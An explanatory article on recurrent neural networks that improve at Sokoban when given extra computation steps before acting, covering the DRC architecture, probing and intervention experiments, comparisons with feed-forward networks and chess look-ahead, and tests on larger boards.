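# Recurrent networks that compute for extra steps before acting, and how to read their behaviour

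## What does it mean for a network to think before it acts?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box moves it one square, provided the next square holds neither a wall nor another box. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost even though the player can keep walking. Artificial intelligence researchers use the game to study neural networks that choose actions, including some that can compute for longer before making a move and often play better when they do.

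*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level where extra computation before acting decides the outcome. The network is a small DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) with 1.29 million parameters. When it acts immediately, it pushes box C one square to the right and then blocks box B's route while moving box A to its target. No later move can undo this. The researchers then held the same network at the starting position for six extra steps, during which it kept computing but its moves had no effect. It then pushed A onto its target first, which left room for B and C. The example is hand-picked, and the same appendix includes a level where the extra steps made the route longer. Still, *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the work, describes a recurring pattern in which the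 agent sometimes locks itself into an unsolvable position but solves the level when given more time.

Sokoban suits this question for two reasons. First, it is hard in general. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. Nobody knows a quick method that works on every level. Second, the player sees the whole board and nothing moves unless the player moves it, so waiting brings no new information. If an agent does better after waiting, the gain has to come from what it computed in the meantime.

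### Ticks and thinking steps

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into an action. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. An environment step is one turn of the game, in which the agent receives one observation and takes one action. A feed-forward policy passes the current observation once through a fixed number of layers and keeps nothing for the next step. A recurrent policy also keeps a set of numbers, called a hidden state, from one step to the next, so its choice of action depends on earlier observations and computations as well.

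Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC and let its recurrent layers run several times within each environment step. Each internal pass is a tick. With $i_t$ for the encoded observation at environment step $t$, $s$ for the hidden state and $f$ for one pass through the layers, $N$ ticks look like this:

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(s_{t,n-1},\, i_t) \ \text{ for } n = 1, \dots, N, \qquad s_t = s_{t,N}$$

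The observation and the weights inside $f$ are the same in every tick; only the hidden state changes. After the last tick, the network computes its move from the hidden state.

A thinking step is an extra step, added by an experimenter, in which the network sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. Guez and colleagues produced such steps by replacing the agent's first few moves with a "no-op", an action without effect. Thinking steps differ from ticks, which are part of the network's design. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues runs three ticks per environment step, so six thinking steps give it eighteen more ticks before its first real move. "Thinking" is only a loose label, because the network runs exactly the same computation in a thinking step as in any other.

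### Layers, ticks and simulation

A designer can give a network more computation per decision by running the same layers for more ticks or by stacking more layers. Stacked layers each have their own weights, and their number is fixed, so all the work has to fit into one pass. For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of this kind, a ResNet (a deep feed-forward network) with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as their DRC. It plays well, but showing it the same board again doesn't help, because it repeats the same computation and reaches the same answer. A recurrent network can in principle run for any number of ticks without additional parameters.

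The remaining option is explicit simulation. The agent has a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, and tries out moves in it before making one in the game. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) built such an agent for Sokoban in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each possible action, the agent generates an imagined sequence of future boards. Another network summarises these sequences, and the policy receives the summary along with the real observation. With five-step sequences, the agent solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for a standard feed-forward agent and 70% for an enlarged one. Fifteen-step sequences raised this to above 90%, with diminishing returns.

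Weber and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the world model with a dummy that returned the current board. The agent kept the same architecture, number of trainable parameters and amount of computation, but it did far worse. So in that design the benefit came from the simulated futures, and computing for longer was not enough by itself.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, classify agents by whether they have an explicit world model and whether they have an explicit search procedure, meaning one that generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. MuZero, a game-playing system, has a learned model and a handcrafted tree search that runs on it. The DRC has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search procedure, which is why its gains from extra time are puzzling. It is also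 harder to inspect than the agent of Weber and colleagues, which produces pictures of future boards that a person can look at. The DRC's ticks produce a hidden state of about 19,000 unlabelled numbers.

### Training without a model

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that it collects more of them. The training is model-free if the agent chooses its actions without a simulator, whether built in or separately learned. The DRC learns by an actor-critic method of this kind. Alongside the policy the network outputs an estimate $v$ of how much reward it will collect from the current position onwards. After the moves have played out, the algorithm compares the reward actually collected, $g_t$, with the estimate, and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

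$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ after the observations $h_t$. If things went better than the estimate, the action becomes more likely in that situation; if worse, less likely. Later rewards count for less. Taufeeque and colleagues shrink a reward by 3% for every step of delay, so one that lies thirty steps ahead counts at about 40% of its face value.

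Training lasted about two billion environment steps. The training data never contained a plan, a worked solution or a signal that looking ahead is good. Any computation in the DRC's ticks that resembles looking ahead arose because the parameters that produced it also produced more reward.

The reward scheme matters for the same reason. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent receives +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and −0.1 for every step. In evaluation, a level ends after 120 steps. The scheme comes from Weber and colleagues, who explained each part. Random play almost never finishes a level, so the agent needs some reward along the way. The penalty for pushing a box off a target stops the agent from collecting endless reward by moving one box on and off, and the step penalty encourages it to finish quickly.

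Ignoring the discount, an agent that solves a level in 30 steps scores 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points. If an early push makes the level unsolvable, and the agent still gets three boxes onto targets before running out of time, it scores 3 − 12 = −9. Six wasted steps lower the score by 0.6, so on these numbers a short delay is worthwhile if it prevents even a small share of fatal mistakes.

How much an agent loses by delaying depends on the penalty for each step, and the papers disagree about its size. Guez and colleagues say they follow the scheme of Weber and colleagues, but they give a penalty of 0.01 per step, a tenth of the figure that Weber and colleagues list. Bush and colleagues also give 0.01. One paper may have repeated another's error, or the agents may have been trained with different penalties. Either way, comparisons of how long different agents delay have to account for the discrepancy.

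### The Boxoban levels

Nearly all of this research uses the same public collection of levels, *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018). Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is 8 × 8.

Weber and colleagues also wrote the level generator. It starts with solid wall and carves out corridors by a random walk. Then it places the player and the targets, sets every box on a target, and plays the game in reverse, pulling boxes away, which guarantees that a solution exists. The generator keeps the position with the highest score, which is the number of times the player switched from one box to another multiplied by the total distance the boxes have travelled. Because the layout is new each time, a network cannot rely on memorised solutions.

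| Set | Levels | How a level got in |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test | straight from the generator |
| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation | a weak DRC failed it ten times out of ten |
| Hard | 3,332 | a stronger DRC also failed it ten times out of ten |

The weak DRC had one layer and one tick, and Guez and colleagues wiped its hidden state at every environment step. It still solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. The stronger one had three layers and three ticks, and they trained it on unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. "Hard" therefore means hard for a network of this family, which may differ from what a person or a conventional search program finds hard. The medium filter kept the levels that a network with no memory and a single tick failed to solve, and those are the levels on which one would expect memory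 and extra ticks to help. A gain from extra time on the medium set is little evidence of its size on ordinary levels, where there is hardly any room for improvement. The DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues, which trained only on unfiltered levels, solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test set and 76.6% of the medium validation set.

### Reading the hidden state

Watching the agent play shows that extra time changes its moves. To find out what it changes inside the network, researchers mostly use probes. A probe is a simple model trained to read one piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The DRC has 192 activations for each square of the board. A linear probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total might mean that a box will move up from that square.

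Suppose there were only two numbers, $h = (1, 2)$, and the probe had learned the weights $p = (3, -1)$. Its score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is low, and the agent pushes the box to the right. Does the agent's choice depend on what the probe reads? A causal intervention tests this by editing the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest edit that lifts the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

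$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

For $\alpha = 11$, the edited activations are $(4, 1)$ and the score is now 11. The network then continues running from these activations. If the agent pushes the box up, the activations steer its behaviour as the probe's reading predicts. If it still pushes the box to the right, the probe may have found something the network does not use.

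The second outcome is common, for several reasons. The probe may calculate the answer itself from a description of the board that any network would contain. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training comparison probes on the raw board and checking that these do much worse. The network may also contain the information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that early work largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds.

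Experiments on other kinds of network support his claim. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe can accurately read the count from the objects' representations, but replacing those representations no longer changes the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flips the answer, even though a probe recovers little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related split among the features that a probe relies on. Removing the features that the model shares with the probe often flips the model's output, while removing the others changes only the probe's reading.

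One of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes of the Sokoban network predicts which way the agent will move from a given square. It scores 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, but edits based on it changed the agent's move as intended in only 7.1% of cases. For a probe that predicts the movement of boxes, the figures are 86.4 and 49.3%. The low success rate for the agent's moves was partly due to the probe, so it isn't good evidence that the network ignores its own future route. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues instead edited individual channels of the hidden state (a channel holds one number for each square). These edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases, on a more lenient count that gave the agent-movement probe 20.7%. A failed intervention is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a piece of information than a successful one is that it does.

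All of this requires access to the network's internals, which most people who deal with an artificial agent will not have. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to save time, which passengers and other drivers would like to know in advance. They note that even knowing the complete policy is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because nobody knows beforehand which situations it will meet. An agent like the DRC adds a difficulty. In the level with boxes A, B and C, somebody who logged only boards and moves would see the same starting board followed by a fatal push in one run and a sound one in the other, with nothing on the board to explain the difference. What can an observer infer from an agent's actions when the computation that decides them happens before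 or between them?

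## How does a recurrent policy differ from a feed-forward one?

The DRC can make a fatal push in one run and a sound one in the next from the same starting board, because its moves depend on both the board and the state it carries over from earlier steps. A feed-forward network carries no such state, so it cannot do this.

### The parts of the DRC

Taufeeque and colleagues give their network the board as a 10 × 10 image with one pixel per square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into 32 grids of numbers (channels), each the size of the board. A convolutional layer calculates a new value for each square from a small patch around it. It uses the same weights at every square, so what it learns about a box in one place applies to boxes elsewhere.

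Next come D ConvLSTM layers. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a kind of recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory like the board: for every square, each layer keeps 32 memory values $c$ and 32 output values $h$. With three layers and 100 squares that makes 19,200 numbers, which together are the hidden state. At tick $n$, layer $d$ updates its share of them:

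$$c_d^{\,n} = F \odot c_d^{\,n-1} + I \odot U, \qquad h_d^{\,n} = O \odot \tanh(c_d^{\,n})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The forget gate $F$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $I$ sets how much of the new content $U$ enters, and the output gate $O$ sets how much the layer passes on. If a memory value is 0.8 and $F = 0.9$, $I = 0.5$ and $U = -0.4$, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. The layer recalculates $F$, $I$, $U$ and $O$ at every tick, mainly from 3 × 3 patches of three inputs: the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own output from the previous tick.

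The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Another connection, called pool-and-inject, takes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted mix to every square at the next tick. A strong signal on any square can then affect all squares, but its location is lost. Guez and colleagues trained versions of the network with one of these connections removed. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good. Without the link from top to bottom, its results varied more and were slightly lower at the end.

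After the last tick, the output head takes the top layer's output from all squares at once and calculates the action probabilities and the value estimate. The head is a feed-forward network with 256 hidden units. Judging by the layer sizes, it holds almost two thirds of the DRC's 1.29 million parameters, while each ConvLSTM layer has about 149,000.

### Nine layers per environment step

Within an environment step, the network applies the update $f$ to its own result N times: $s_t = f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t)\dots, i_t), i_t)$. Each $f$ runs the D layers once, so an environment step applies D × N layers in sequence, or nine for DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps add 54 layers, so the first real move comes after 63 layers instead of nine.

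A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, though it can have many. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has nine blocks of three convolutions, so it applies 27 layers in sequence before its first move, three times as many as the DRC. This comparison is rough, since a ConvLSTM layer does more than a single convolution. By its third environment step, the DRC has also applied 27 layers in sequence, because it continues from its previous state while the ResNet starts again from the image.

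Repeating layers adds no parameters. With the layer sizes above, DRC(9,1), which runs nine separate layers once per step, would need about 2.18 million parameters to apply as many layers per step as DRC(3,3). However, repeated layers use the same weights in every tick. Each layer of a ResNet can specialise in one stage of the work, whereas a ConvLSTM layer has to do something that stays useful when the network repeats it. Training repeats the layer many times, since an episode of 120 steps contains 360 ticks.

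The DRC also keeps partial results between environment steps. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing what the trained network had carried over in the channels that mark future moves. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. This network clearly depends on stored results, but the test doesn't measure how well a network would play if it were trained without them from the start.

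### One board, different moves

Because a recurrent policy also uses its hidden state, the same board can lead to different moves. Let $G$ stand for the whole update of one environment step, and suppose a level starts with the encoded board $i_0$ and the hidden state $s_0$. If an experimenter adds $k$ thinking steps, the probabilities for the first real move are

$$p_k = \text{head}\big(G^{\,k+1}(s_0,\, i_0)\big)$$

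where $G^{\,k+1}$ means applying $G$ to the same board $k+1$ times. Without thinking steps, the network applies it once; with six, it applies it seven times. The probabilities come out the same only if the extra rounds leave them unchanged, for instance because the hidden state has settled. In the level with boxes A, B and C, it had not settled after one round, and the agent solved the level only after seven.

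An observer can study a feed-forward agent by keeping a table of boards and counting how often each move follows, because the agent draws its move from the same probabilities each time it sees the same board. If it always takes its most probable move and returns to an earlier board, it will repeat the same loop until time runs out. Such a table doesn't work for a recurrent agent because it lumps together cases that differ in how the agent reached the board and how long it has been computing. A complete record of the observations since the start of the level determines the hidden state, but only someone who has the network's weights can calculate it.

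Sokoban's current board shows the full state of the level, so remembering earlier boards gives the network no further information about it. The hidden state can still help by carrying over unfinished computation from earlier steps.

### How far information travels

The kernel sizes limit how fast that work can spread across the board. A 3 × 3 kernel combines a square with its immediate neighbours, including diagonals, so one layer moves information at most one square. If we ignore pool-and-inject, nine layers move it at most nine squares per environment step.

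The same reasoning proves that, on a large enough board, a network that can repeat its layers can do computations that a fixed stack cannot. If two boards differ only in a square more than $L$ squares away from the player, a network made only of $L$ layers with 3 × 3 kernels computes the same values at the player's square for both boards, whatever its weights. If the network can repeat its layers, it can run for longer, so that information about the difference reaches the player's square.

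The result is inconclusive for the Boxoban levels. Their playable area is 8 × 8, so no two squares are more than seven apart, and nine layers are enough to carry information across it. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues show that the DRC's encoder and first gate together act like one 9 × 9 kernel, which already reaches four squares in every direction. The head then combines information from all squares. A board of fixed size also has finitely many positions, so a big enough feed-forward network could in principle store a good move for each.

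The limit matters more for routes, because a box that has to go around walls may travel much further than the straight-line distance. If a network lays out a route one square per layer, as the DRC's kernels largely do, a 30-square route takes 30 layers from one end, or four environment steps. Working from both ends at once takes 15 layers, or two steps. Most single routes are much shorter, because the median whole solution on the unfiltered training levels is also 30 moves, and that covers four boxes and the walking in between. On these figures, a few environment steps give the DRC enough layers to lay out a typical route, but we can't infer how many it needs to find a good one.

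### The comparisons of 2019

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks to find out which features matter. They trained all the networks on unfiltered Sokoban levels. The table gives the percentage of test levels each one solved after 20 million and one billion environment steps.

| Network | Keeps a hidden state | Works on a grid | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | yes | 80 | 99 |
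| ResNet | no | yes | 14 | 96 |
| CNN (plain convolutional layers) | no | yes | 25 | 92 |
| Flat LSTM, three layers and three ticks | yes | no | 5 | 74 |

The imagination-augmented agent, which tries out moves in a learned simulator, reached 21% and 84% in the same tests. It scored lower than originally published, which Guez and colleagues attribute to changes in training, such as a fixed set of levels and a simulator trained alongside the agent. Two networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm ended at 56% and 57%.

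The DRC's lead is largest early in training and shrinks to three points over the ResNet by the end. Recurrence alone does not explain this lead, since it helps little here without a grid. The flat LSTM is also recurrent, but it did worse than both feed-forward networks. It compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers before its recurrent layers, so it loses the arrangement of the squares.

The ResNet has a grid but no recurrence, and it also differs from the DRC in depth, kernel size, gates, pooling and parameter count. The exact parameter counts are uncertain. Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million for the ResNet and 2.0 million for the DRC, while the versions rebuilt by Taufeeque and colleagues have 3.07 million and 1.29 million. Guez's team privately confirmed to Taufeeque's team that some of the published counts were typos. The ResNet has more parameters in both sets of figures, so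 a lack of parameters is unlikely to explain its lower score.

Unfiltered levels are a weak test of memory, since even the memoryless network that Guez and colleagues used to sort levels solved most of them. To isolate the value of carrying results forward, one would train two copies of DRC(3,3) with the same parameter count, grid and ticks, and wipe the state of one at every environment step.

The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues includes harder levels. After two billion training steps, their ResNet solved 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels, 1.4 points less than their DRC. On the medium levels it solved 59.4%, 17.2 points less than the DRC. The larger gap is consistent with the idea that harder levels benefit more from computation kept from earlier steps, but the other differences between the two networks could also explain it.

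Guez and colleagues also kept the ConvLSTM and compared different ways of arranging nine layer applications per step. One layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times, DRC(3,3). Nine separate layers, DRC(9,1), learned more slowly at first and then reached a similar score to DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels. When trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), with 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. So sharing weights between ticks seems to speed up early learning, but it may slightly lower the final score. DRC(9,1)'s higher score isn't evidence against recurrence, because both networks carry a hidden state from one environment step to the next. DRC(9,1) also has more parameters, which may fully explain its higher score.

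DRC(3,3), which has more layers and ticks than DRC(1,1), also did better on unfamiliar levels. After training on only 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). Again, DRC(3,3) also has more parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether layers, ticks or parameters were responsible.

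In other environments, recurrence has a more obvious use as memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), agents learned to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 world while seeing only a 9 × 11 window of it. They did much worse when a feed-forward network replaced the recurrent core. But the agents have to remember where they found food, so this result cannot show whether recurrence also helps by giving the network more time to compute.

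### Look-ahead in a single pass

At least one feed-forward chess network seems to consider future moves without repeated ticks, rather than relying only on rules of thumb about the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without the tree search that the engine normally combines with it. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and chooses a move in one pass.

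The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because rules of thumb are less likely to be enough to solve those. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where nothing happens until the third move.

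To test this, they changed one detail of the board, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original position. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the 61 squares without a special role lowered them by an average of 0.55. They also found a connection, controlled by a single number, that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

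The interventions make this much stronger evidence than the probe alone. The evidence comes from selected puzzles that Leela gets right and follows only one line of play, so it does not show that the network compares alternatives.

A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), looked further ahead and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves (counting both players), with the seventh close to the limit. When Cruz disturbed the squares of one good line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it represents more than one. The effects varied a lot with the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent immediately captures the piece that just moved. In some other types of position, no single attention head (a part of the network that moves information between squares)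 had a strong effect. Leela's look-ahead may therefore be a collection of mechanisms for particular situations, much less general than a search procedure.

The network may also find a good line without playing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, switched off the contributions of Leela's later layers one by one to see which move the network would choose at each depth. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. These puzzles still showed the signs of look-ahead, including the effect of the connection between the two squares. The late layers tended to favour safer moves, often over a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles,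 the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

A feed-forward network cannot recover an answer lost in this way, because another pass over the same position produces the same move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers such moves if its tree search runs for long enough. The search, which runs outside the network, adds the kind of extra computation that a recurrent network can do by itself.

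Leela learned to imitate the results of a tree search, as Jenner and colleagues point out, so its training data rewarded look-ahead. The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues is a closer comparison to the DRC, since both learned Sokoban by the same model-free method.

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a probe trained to predict from the ResNet's activations which way boxes would move. Its F1 score was 84.5, close to the corresponding DRC probe's 86.4, although the two scores come from different sets of levels. It still predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The ResNet probe also had 1,024 inputs per square instead of 192, which gives it more capacity to work out the answer itself. The paper's introduction calls the ResNet's plan representation causal, but the appendix reports only probes, with no attempt to change the agent's moves by editing the plan. The probe results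 are reasonable evidence that the ResNet's activations contain information about distant moves, but much weaker evidence that the ResNet uses that information.

Probes on single layers of the ResNet scored up to 63.9, with scores improving through the early and middle layers. The ResNet seems to build up its prediction layer by layer, as the DRC does over ticks. But its predictions did not improve from one environment step to the next, because it recalculates everything at each step. The smallest recurrent network, DRC(1,1), solves fewer medium levels than the ResNet, yet the plan a probe reads from it improves when it gets thinking steps. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether its next move depends on how long it has been computing.

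## What changes when the network gets more time, and does more time always help?

The direct way to test whether an agent's moves depend on its computing time is to give it more time. Guez and colleagues did this with DRC networks already trained on unfiltered levels, adding up to ten no-ops at the start of each level before letting the agent play as usual. Across five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the solve rate rose by about 5%.

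A fully connected LSTM, which is recurrent but does not work on a grid, did not improve in the same test, so memory and extra time are not enough to make a network play better.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC. With six thinking steps it solved an extra 4.7% of levels, and the gain shrank slightly as they increased the steps to sixteen. This network's actions don't include a no-op, so in training it received the same board twice in a row only when a move had no effect, such as walking into a wall. Training had therefore not specifically prepared it for a long wait at the start.

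In a passage about the work of Guez's team, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give the same 4.7% but attribute it to showing the network the first observation ten times. This matches neither original report. Guez's team used up to ten no-ops and gave the gain only as "about 5%", while the 4.7% comes from the 2024 test with six steps. Taufeeque and colleagues probably combined the number from one experiment with the set-up of the other. The gains are so similar that the discrepancy matters little, but anyone who quotes 4.7% should quote it with six steps.

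An appendix to the 2024 paper breaks the result down by level:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher total reward with them | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower reward with them | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

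With extra steps before acting, the network's solve rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3%. It solves 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail but fails 3% of those it would otherwise solve, so it gains about three levels for each one it loses.

Some of these changes probably don't come from better planning. Extra steps alter the hidden state, and any alteration can change which move the network picks when two are rated closely. But if all the changes arose this way, gains and losses would be about equally common. Gains are three times as common, so the extra time itself must help.

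### Fewer hasty pushes

Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. Without the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier, on average, than in the successful run. It also placed the second and third boxes too early.

The reward scheme encourages this haste, because the discount makes the point for a box worth about 11% less if the box arrives four steps later. On most unfiltered levels the quick push does no harm, but sometimes the box then blocks another and the agent can no longer finish the level.

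Extra time could help in two ways. It might only stop the agent from making a fatal mistake in its first few moves, before the network has computed enough about the board, or it might let the network find a better solution than it would have found while playing. Taufeeque and colleagues think both happen. They point out that even without thinking steps, the first box reaches its target after more than six steps on average. They conclude that many bad placements come later than the first six moves, so the benefit can't come only from blocking those moves. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the fatal push may come well before any box reaches a target. In the level with boxes A, B and C, the trouble began with a push that didn't put a box on a target.

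Extra time also changes play on levels the network already solves without it. In one example, with no thinking steps, the agent walks back and forth several times before it touches a box, but with six it goes straight to the right one. In another, with the extra steps, the agent pushes box B onto its target first and then goes back for the other three, which takes longer than its original route.

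When Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the smallest number of thinking steps at which the network solved them, the average length of the optimal solution rose from group to group. The smaller DRC(1,1) also solves more levels with thinking steps, but its newly solved levels do not get longer as the number of steps goes up. This suggests that the larger network can use additional time on longer problems in a way that the smaller one can't. Repeated attempts could also explain the larger network's pattern. It had already failed each level in the eight-step group at every smaller number tried, and harder levels may need more attempts even if the time itself contributes nothing. But in that case, solution length should rise for DRC(1,1) too.

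Solution length is only one measure of difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues also solved the levels with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always continues from the position with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of the moves still needed. They recorded how many positions the algorithm had to expand, meaning how often it had to generate all the positions reachable in one move, before it found the best solution. This number did not track the thinking steps that the DRC needed.

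The DRC could still be searching, because the missing correlation shows only that different levels are hard for it and for this version of A\*. The estimate $h$ in this version adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target and ignores walls and other boxes, so A\* does a lot of unnecessary search on levels where boxes have to take detours. A different estimate would make different levels hard for A\*.

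### How the effect develops in training

The planning effect is the rise in the solve rate when an experimenter adds thinking steps at the start. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it throughout training by comparing eight thinking steps with none. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million environment steps, or 3.5% of the total, so the network learned to use extra time while it was still a mediocre player. Even at 100 million steps, it solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels but only 47.9% of the medium ones.

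The effect then grew a little until about 200 million steps. After that it stayed roughly stable on the hard levels and slowly declined on the medium ones. (Elsewhere the researchers describe it as still increasing on the hard levels, but both descriptions agree that it did not fade there.)

Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learns better rules of thumb for when to take its time on medium levels, which makes it less short-sighted by default. This has some support, since the trained agent sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box, which gives it extra ticks. If so, an experimenter who adds more time would be giving the network something it already has. The training curves do not test this idea.

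A simpler explanation fits the curves about as well. The network failed 52% of the medium levels after 100 million steps of training, and 23% by the end. If thinking steps fixed the same fraction of failures throughout, the planning effect would shrink by more than half because there were fewer failures to fix. More failures remain on hard levels, so the effect would last longer there. Plotting the share of failures that thinking steps fix could separate the two explanations. If the network has learned when to take its time, this share should fall on medium levels along with the planning effect.

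### Larger boards

If the network had learned a general method that only needed time, it should be able to solve much bigger puzzles by running for longer. The original DRC cannot attempt them because its output head takes values from exactly 100 squares, though its ConvLSTM layers can process grids of other sizes.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore removed the head and used probes to read the next move from the last ConvLSTM layer. The probes give a reading at every square, so the researchers combined the average reading, the maximum reading and the share of squares with a positive reading. They fitted the weights of this combination to imitate the original head on 3,000 ordinary levels. The replacement reached 83% accuracy on the training levels and 77.9% on medium validation levels, so it plays less reliably than the original network.

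In a test on a public set of levels from 23 collections, the network had up to 1,000 steps per level. Without further training, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 38 of 203 that were larger in one direction. The largest boards it solved had three to four times the area of a training level, and some had three to four times as many boxes. It solved only 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size, so size was not the only obstacle. Its scores roughly followed how hard the levels are for humans. It solved 87% of a collection made for children and none of the levels in six other collections.

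The researchers also tested 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. On one level, XSokoban-29, the network succeeded only with 128 steps, which amounts to 1,152 layers of computation before the first move. On another level, it needed at least 32. It solved a third level with anything from 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

Across whole collections, the benefit was small. According to the paper, most collections gained from two to four steps but no more, with XSokoban as the only exception. But in its results table, three collections did best at 16 steps and one at 64. These late gains were often only a single level. XSokoban went from one solved level out of 40 to two, and the collection that peaked at 64 steps gained one level out of 155. The table also reports the best setting for each collection, chosen after the fact, which would make thinking steps look useful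 even if they only changed at random which levels were solved. XSokoban-29 is a striking but rare example of what long computation can do.

A second test used levels whose main difficulty was length. Taufeeque and colleagues built square boards where the agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is obvious to a person, but it gets longer as the board grows. The network solved these zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15. From 16 × 16 onwards it failed no matter how many thinking steps it was given. It still pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

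This failure, which lack of time cannot explain, likely occurs because the trained weights cannot hold a very long route together. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the kernels that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level.

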